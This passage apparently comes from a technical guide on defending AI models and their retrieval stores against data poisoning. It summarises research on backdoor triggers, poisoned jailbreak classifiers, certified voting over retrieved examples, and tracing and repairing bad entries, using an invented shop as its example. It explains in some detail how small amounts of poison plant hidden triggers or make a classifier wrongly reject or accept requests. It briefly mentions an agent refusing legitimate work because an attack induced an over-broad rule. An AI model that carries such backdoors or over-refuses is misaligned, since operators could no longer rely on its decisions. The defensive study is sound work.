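Training data can be poisoned too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. A developer who limits untrusted material to a fixed percentage of the data therefore gets less protection as the dataset grows.

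Fast retraining gives attackers another opportunity. Some developers use a safety classifier, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, and retrain it whenever a new jailbreak appears. They start with a few real attacks and have a language model write variations on each one to get enough training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker corrupts some of the jailbreaks used in this process.

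In some tests, poisoning 1% of the training data made the classifier reject harmless requests that had a feature the attacker had chosen, including 98% of questions about professional law and 100% of multiple-choice questions. A classifier trained on clean data rejected almost none of them. In other tests, the poisoned classifier accepted up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a cue the attacker had chosen. The attacker needed only 18 corrupted submissions to poison 1% of the data, because the language model wrote about three training examples from each.

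Huang and colleagues screened the submissions with another model, which caught about 90% of the corrupted ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. They also replaced the model that wrote the variations with one trained to ignore hidden instructions, which cut the false alarms in the test on legal questions from 98% to zero. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers expect attackers who adapt to do better.

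Small amounts of poison can also have a large effect in a store, since a few entries can dominate the results for one topic. The main difference is that an auditor can read the stored text afterward. When a single attack caused the SED defense to write an overly broad rule, Noor and Jiang could read the rule and see why the agent was refusing legitimate work. A poisoned classifier contains no such text, so an auditor has to find the affected requests by testing.

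### Using clean examples to correct a poisoned model

Retrieved examples can partly repair a model that someone else has poisoned. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B on data that was 10% poisoned, so that a hidden cue in a request made the model give the attacker's chosen label. They tested four kinds of cue on three classification tasks.

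The researchers then added clean, correctly labeled examples to the prompt, using five per label in the random selection. The defender didn't need to know the cue or have access to the weights. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four kinds of cue:

| Task | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples | Random examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 92% | 43% | 49% | 33% |
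| Emotions in tweets, 4 labels | 59% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Types of question, 6 labels | 88% | 12% | 15% | 3% |

Explanations of why each label was correct helped most. Choosing the examples most similar to the request worked worse than choosing them at random in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and cue, so the usual way of retrieving examples may not be the best defense here.

The results varied widely even with explanations. The success rate of one attack on question types fell from 100% to 0.2%, while that of one on film reviews fell only from 99% to 53%. The number of examples may partly explain the difference, since five per label means 10 for film reviews and 30 for question types. The explained examples barely changed accuracy on clean film reviews, but lowered it by 5 to 9 points on the other tasks.

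Mo and colleagues tested a small, now old model on choosing labels, which is simpler than handling a customer's request. Their results support using clean examples as a stopgap when an operator can't replace a suspect model, but not relying on them to make the model safe, since a third of the attacks on film reviews still worked.

### Repairing and tracing mistakes

Suppose the shop learns that a bad example has taught its model to skip the code. If the example is in the retrieval store, the shop can delete it, along with any later entries that copied it, and the next customer should get the right response. If the shop trained the model on the example, deleting it from the dataset doesn't fix the model until the shop retrains from a copy saved before that training. Further training on good examples may be quicker, but Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the bad behavior can remain.

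Some fine-tuning is easier to reverse. Kumar and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can stay separate from the original model. The shop could remove a faulty adapter immediately, but it would lose everything else the adapter had taught the model. It can't remove the effect of one example the way it can delete one entry.

A store also makes better use of a single correction. A manager who finds a new mistake usually has one or two examples of it, and in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama learned more from a few examples in the prompt than from training on them. Developers can retrain quickly, as they do with safety classifiers, but they first have to generate enough data, and they should test the new model before using it.

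Policies that change often are particularly unsuitable for training, because retrieved examples of the new policy then have to override the old weights. Suppose the shop has trained its model to grant refunds without a photograph, and the odds are 100 to 1 that it will. If each example of the new policy improves the odds of asking for a photograph by a factor of 5, then with two examples in the prompt, the odds are still 4 to 1 that the model follows the old policy. With three, the odds are only 1.25 to 1 that it follows the new one.

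Mistakes are also easier to trace with a store than with a fine-tuned model. If the software logs which entries it put in each prompt, an investigator can rerun a request without a suspect entry and see whether the response changes. Responses may vary between runs, so the investigator should repeat the test several times. To test a training example this way, the shop would have to train another model without it.

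Even fine-tuning may not give a clear answer, because the same data can produce models that behave differently. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data, which included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and an instruction meant to stop the model from adopting his identity. They then tested the copies with a harmless instruction to be funny when role-playing. Some copies never identified themselves as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. An auditor who has read the training data therefore still has to test the model the operator will use.

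### Cost per request

Retrieved examples add text to every prompt, while fine-tuning costs money each time the operator trains and tests a model. Fine-tuning is cheaper if

N × t × p > F

Fine-tuning costs less than adding examples to every prompt when N × t × p > F, where N is the number of requests before the next retraining, t is the number of tokens the examples add to each prompt, p is the price per token, and F is the cost of one round of training and testing. Suppose the shop's three examples add 600 tokens, a million input tokens cost $1, and a round of training and testing costs $3,000. The examples then cost $0.0006 per request, so fine-tuning pays for itself after 5 million requests.

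Reply length can also affect the cost. In the advice study, replies averaged 195 words with retrieved examples and 145 after fine-tuning. If the extra 50 words come to about 67 tokens, and a million output tokens cost $5, the store's cost rises to about $0.0009 per request. Fine-tuning would then pay for itself after about 3.2 million requests.

These prices are invented, but the formula shows why frequent policy changes favor a store. If the shop had to retrain every month, it would need millions of requests a month for fine-tuning to save money. A fine-tuned model may still need some examples in its prompt, which would reduce the saving.

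### What to train and what to store

The table below applies this evidence to the shop, though no study described here tests the division as a whole. For an operator who rents a model and can't fine-tune it, "training" means choosing a model whose developer has already trained and tested the behavior.

| Behavior | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with serious harm | Training | The model has to refuse even if the store is empty, unavailable or poisoned, and the rule rarely changes. |
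| Being honest, and challenging people when necessary | Training | Nobody can write an example for every situation. The training data should be varied, and the tests should differ from it. |
| Following current refund rules, prices and tool instructions | Store | These change too often for retraining, and staff need to see which version the model is using. |
| Correcting a newly discovered mistake | Store | One reviewed example can take effect the same day. |
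| Using the shop's tone and layout | Store, or training if there are enough requests | Mistakes do little harm, so cost can decide. |
| Recognizing new kinds of attack | Both | Reviewed cases in a store give quick protection. Training a classifier on them can follow once someone has checked the data for poison. |
| Resisting long runs of bad examples | Both | Training has flattened the effect only over the lengths it covered, so the operator should also limit how many examples reach the prompt. |
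| Asking for a code before changing an address | Both | Training maintains the habit when retrieval fails, and the store shows the current procedure. Software should also block the change until the customer has entered the code. |

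## Testing a store before and during deployment

An operator can test a fixed prompt by running it on many requests, because its examples never change. With a store, the examples differ from one request to the next. If a store holds 1,000 entries and the retriever returns five, the number of possible sets is

C(1,000, 5) = (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion

Most of these sets will never occur, because the retriever returns entries that resemble the same request. But the sets that do occur depend on what users write, so the operator can't list them in advance and can only test a sample. Every edit also changes which sets can occur. Adding one entry makes another 41 billion sets possible, and rewording the request in an old entry can make the retriever return it for customers who would not have received it before.

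### A test procedure

The operator should first write down which attacker the store has to withstand and how many failures are acceptable. The shop might choose a customer with one account who wants to redirect someone else's parcel. This customer can send any message and rate the replies, but can't see the stored examples. The shop would need a separate test for a contractor who can upload examples.

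Next, the operator runs the same requests with no examples, with random examples and with retrieved ones, keeping the written instructions the same. The run with no examples shows what the model would do if the operator had to switch the store off. Comparing the random and retrieved runs shows how much the retriever itself adds, since Meade and colleagues found that almost any safe examples can improve a model's tone.

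The operator then adds known bad and outdated entries to a copy of the store. The log should record separately whether the retriever returned each planted entry and whether the model followed it, because the two problems need different fixes. Yang and colleagues recorded them separately in *MemoryDojo*. If an agent writes to the store, the test should run over several sessions. Yang and colleagues compared the memory before and after the poisoned session, which let them distinguish the original poison from later copies.

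Suppose the shop tests 400 requests on each of two topics and gets these invented results. Each figure is the share of requests the model handled according to policy.

| Version tested | Address changes | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, no examples | 90% | 88% |
| Random examples | 91% | 80% |
| Retrieved examples | 99% | 97% |
| Retrieved, with bad address entries added | 72% | 95% |
| Retrieved, with outdated refund entries added | 97% | 61% |

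On both topics, the model does better with the clean store than with no examples. But the bad entries make it handle address changes worse than it would with no examples, so the shop should stop retrieving examples for that topic as soon as it suspects poisoning. An average over all topics could hide this harm, especially if the affected topic is small. The one-point gap between no examples and random examples for address changes could easily be due to chance.

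Planted entries can also test the people who audit the store. Suppose the shop hides 20 bad entries in a copy, and reviewers find 15 of them, along with six bad entries that nobody planted. If real bad entries are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about three quarters of the real ones too, so the store held about eight and about two remain.

The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the store, the retriever or the model. After a small edit to the store, the operator can save time by first running the retriever on all the test requests, then running the model only on those whose retrieved examples changed or came back in a different order. A new language model needs the full test.

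### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose the shop runs 3,000 independent test requests and the model never skips the code. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. After a test with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

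Running 100 requests 30 times each would give less assurance, because a request that works once will usually work again. That test is closer to 100 independent runs, which put the failure rate below about 3%. The 0.1% limit also covers only the failures the judge detects. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Liu and colleagues' judge model missed more than half in one sample.

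The result applies only to requests like those in the sample. If 1% of customers ask about address changes, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 such requests. If none of those 30 fails, the shop can conclude only that the failure rate on that topic is below about 10%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 requests about address changes alone, again with no failures.

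No sample of ordinary requests can put an upper limit on how often an attacker will succeed. Suppose one message in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model skip the code. The shop's 3,000 requests have only a 0.3% chance of including that phrase, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Attackers can also choose the wording of the text they plant. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that retrievers never returned ordinary malicious text for natural requests, but nearly always returned text that an attacker had tuned.

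Testers should therefore also look for failures as the specified attacker would, adjusting each attempt based on the last. Even if they find none, a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

### Answering from each example separately

An operator can also design the system so that a few bad entries can't change the outcome, whatever they contain. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). In their method, RobustRAG, the model answers from each retrieved passage separately, so a bad passage can corrupt only one answer, and software then combines the answers.

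Suppose the shop retrieves nine examples and shows them to the model one at a time. With seven of them, the model decides to ask for a code, and with the other two it decides to change the address immediately. An attacker who alters one of the seven votes takes it from the majority and gives it to the minority, so the lead shrinks by two. After two altered votes, the result is 5 to 4, and the shop still asks for a code. After three, it is 4 to 5. In general, a lead of a votes to b survives t altered votes if

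a − t > b + t

With k = 3, even a unanimous vote survives only one altered example.

According to Xiang and colleagues, when an attacker adds passages, the lead among the good passages must be larger than the number added. They count only the good passages that stay in the top k, since each added passage can push one out.

The tests of RobustRAG used small models, ten retrieved passages and an attacker who could control one of them. On multiple-choice questions, the method certified 69% to 71% of the answers, meaning that they were provably right whatever the bad passage contained. On short open questions, it certified only 26% to 38%. With five bad passages out of ten, it certified none. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

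### Where voting gets harder

Voting needs a fixed set of choices, which free text doesn't have. "I've sent you a code" and "Please confirm the code first" express the same decision in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. Another combines the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token. Both can lose detail. When Mistral-7B wrote biographies with no attack, these methods lowered its quality score from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71.

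An attacker can exploit differences in wording, as Sharma (2026) showed in *SMSR*, which applies voting to a memory that agents can write to. In a test on 15 questions about company policy, the planted claim came out in the same words each time, while the good answers varied. The attack therefore succeeded on 14 questions when software counted identical answers, but on only two when it grouped answers by meaning. The second result was partly luck, since the attack succeeded against grouping by meaning in 37.8% of 450 trials.

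Sharma's method retrieves 20 candidate memories and has the model answer five times, each time using five candidates drawn at random. If one candidate is bad, each draw has a 25% chance of including it, and there is a 10.4% chance that at least three of the five draws include it. With three bad candidates, the chance that at least three draws include one or more of them is 68.4%. In 450 trials with one bad candidate among about 20, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

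These limits assume that the attacker needs three of the five votes, but two malicious votes could tie with two correct ones because the method returns the most common of three verdicts (correct, malicious or neither). An operator would have to settle ties in favor of the safe answer. A judge that can recognize malicious answers could discard them without a vote. The shop would do better to vote on something it can observe, such as whether the reply asks for a code.

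Other successors to RobustRAG select whole documents or combine their embeddings:

- *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document alone, then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. With GPT-4o-mini and one bad document in ten, it scored 78 to 79 on biographies, compared with about 61 for RobustRAG. Its guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are bad and that the software rarely misjudges a contradiction.
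- *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of retrieved texts and picks one near the center of the majority. More than half of the combinations have to be clean. If it takes ten texts in pairs, two bad texts leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21. The guarantee limits how far the embedding can shift, not whether the answer is right.
- *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes texts that affect a separate model's internal state in an unusual way. Its guarantee requires a majority of good texts, and bad texts that look different from them inside that model. The researchers don't claim that every false text will.

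All of these studies tested factual answers, and none certified a demonstration store. A contradiction filter could harm such a store, because the shop's examples about parcels before and after dispatch are supposed to conflict.

Agent actions are harder still, because several details have to be right together. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers payments, where those details are the payee, the amount and the account. Its method checks each detail separately and counts sources by who controls them, so copies of one document count as one vote. To tolerate c corrupted sources, it needs more than 2c independent sources that agree.

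Such agreement is rare. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, only about 15% had three or more apparently independent sources. When there isn't enough evidence, the method takes no action and refers the matter to a human. An operator that uses voting across examples should also count copies only once, because an agent may have turned one poisoned run into many similar entries.

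All of these methods fail when a topic is full of bad entries. If five of the nine retrieved examples are bad, the majority vote can be wrong even if the rest of the store is clean.

### Tracing a failure to an entry

To investigate failures, the operator needs a log of every response. It should list the entries in the prompt and their order, the versions of the store, instructions and model, and any action the model took. Without these details, the operator may blame the wrong component. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that a log-analysis method attributed all 64 failures caused by stored entries to the model, whereas a method that tested the effect of entries directly found the responsible entry 87.5% of the time.

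The simplest such test is to rerun the request many times with and without the suspect entry. Suppose the model skips the code in 8 of 20 reruns with the entry and in none of 20 without it. If the entry made no difference, all eight failures would fall in the reruns with the entry only about once in 600 times.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. It scores each memory by how much removing it reduces the harm:

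influence = harm with the memory − harm without it

It combines this influence score with a second score for memories that conflict with similar ones, then deletes those ranked most suspicious. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, where 20% of the memories were poisoned, this cut the attack success rate from 70% to 0%. Using the influence score alone cut it only to 32%. When several bad memories support the same answer, removing one may not change the answer. With only five examples in a prompt, an investigator could avoid this problem by testing all 32 combinations.

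The perfect result depended on how much weight each score received. The attack still succeeded 34% of the time with somewhat less weight on influence, and 29% of the time with somewhat more. Tan and colleagues also retested the agent on the tasks they had used to find the bad memories, so the result doesn't show how well the cleanup works on new requests. When 25% of the memories were poisoned, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after the cleanup. Tan and colleagues suggest that rolling back the whole memory may work better in that case.

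Several other tools trace wrong answers to retrieved documents. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports over 97.4% accuracy, with fewer than 2.7% of good texts wrongly flagged and fewer than 3.2% of poisoned texts missed. *TracLLM* (2025) can also find the texts that support a correct answer, which could help an operator avoid deleting useful entries. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each part of the prompt, but an operator who rents a model usually can't see these weights. These tools target false facts and hidden instructions, and may be less accurate at tracing an error to a demonstration that only leaves out a step.

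### Repairing the store and falling back

Once the shop finds a bad entry, it should suspend that entry and any derived from it. It can then search the log for every request whose prompt contained one of these entries, and replay those requests without them. The replay should run in a test system that can't send parcels or pay refunds.

Suppose the entry appeared in 400 prompts, and the model makes a different decision in 30 of the replays. Staff can contact those 30 customers first, although replaying can't recover parcels that have already gone to a thief. They should also check every other address change among the 400, because a single replay can miss a failure that happens only sometimes.

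If there are too many bad entries to trace, the shop can restore an earlier copy of the store. The copy has to predate the first bad entry, which may have gone unused for months before the first failure. Restoring it may bring back outdated examples and remove recent corrections, so the shop should update the examples, reapply the corrections and repeat its tests before using the restored store.

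Meanwhile, the model still has to answer customers. The right fallback depends on which check failed:

| Problem | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The retriever fails or finds no close match | Use the written rules and a few fixed, reviewed examples |
| A vote has too small a lead | Take no action and refer the request to a person |
| One topic fails its tests | Stop retrieving examples for that topic |
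| The shop finds a bad entry | Suspend it and its descendants, then replay the affected requests |
| Bad entries are widespread, or nobody knows how they got in | Stop using examples and new entries until a restored copy passes its tests |

Using no examples is a sensible fallback only if the operator has tested it. In the invented results above, the model handled 90% of address changes correctly with no examples, which is better than 72% with a poisoned store but still leaves one in ten wrong.

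An attacker might trigger the fallback on purpose. Pandey and colleagues consider attackers who try to make a system refuse to act. If the shop's model is easier to trick without examples, an attacker could plant obviously bad entries to get the store switched off. The software that blocks an address change until the customer enters the code should therefore keep running whether the store is on or off.
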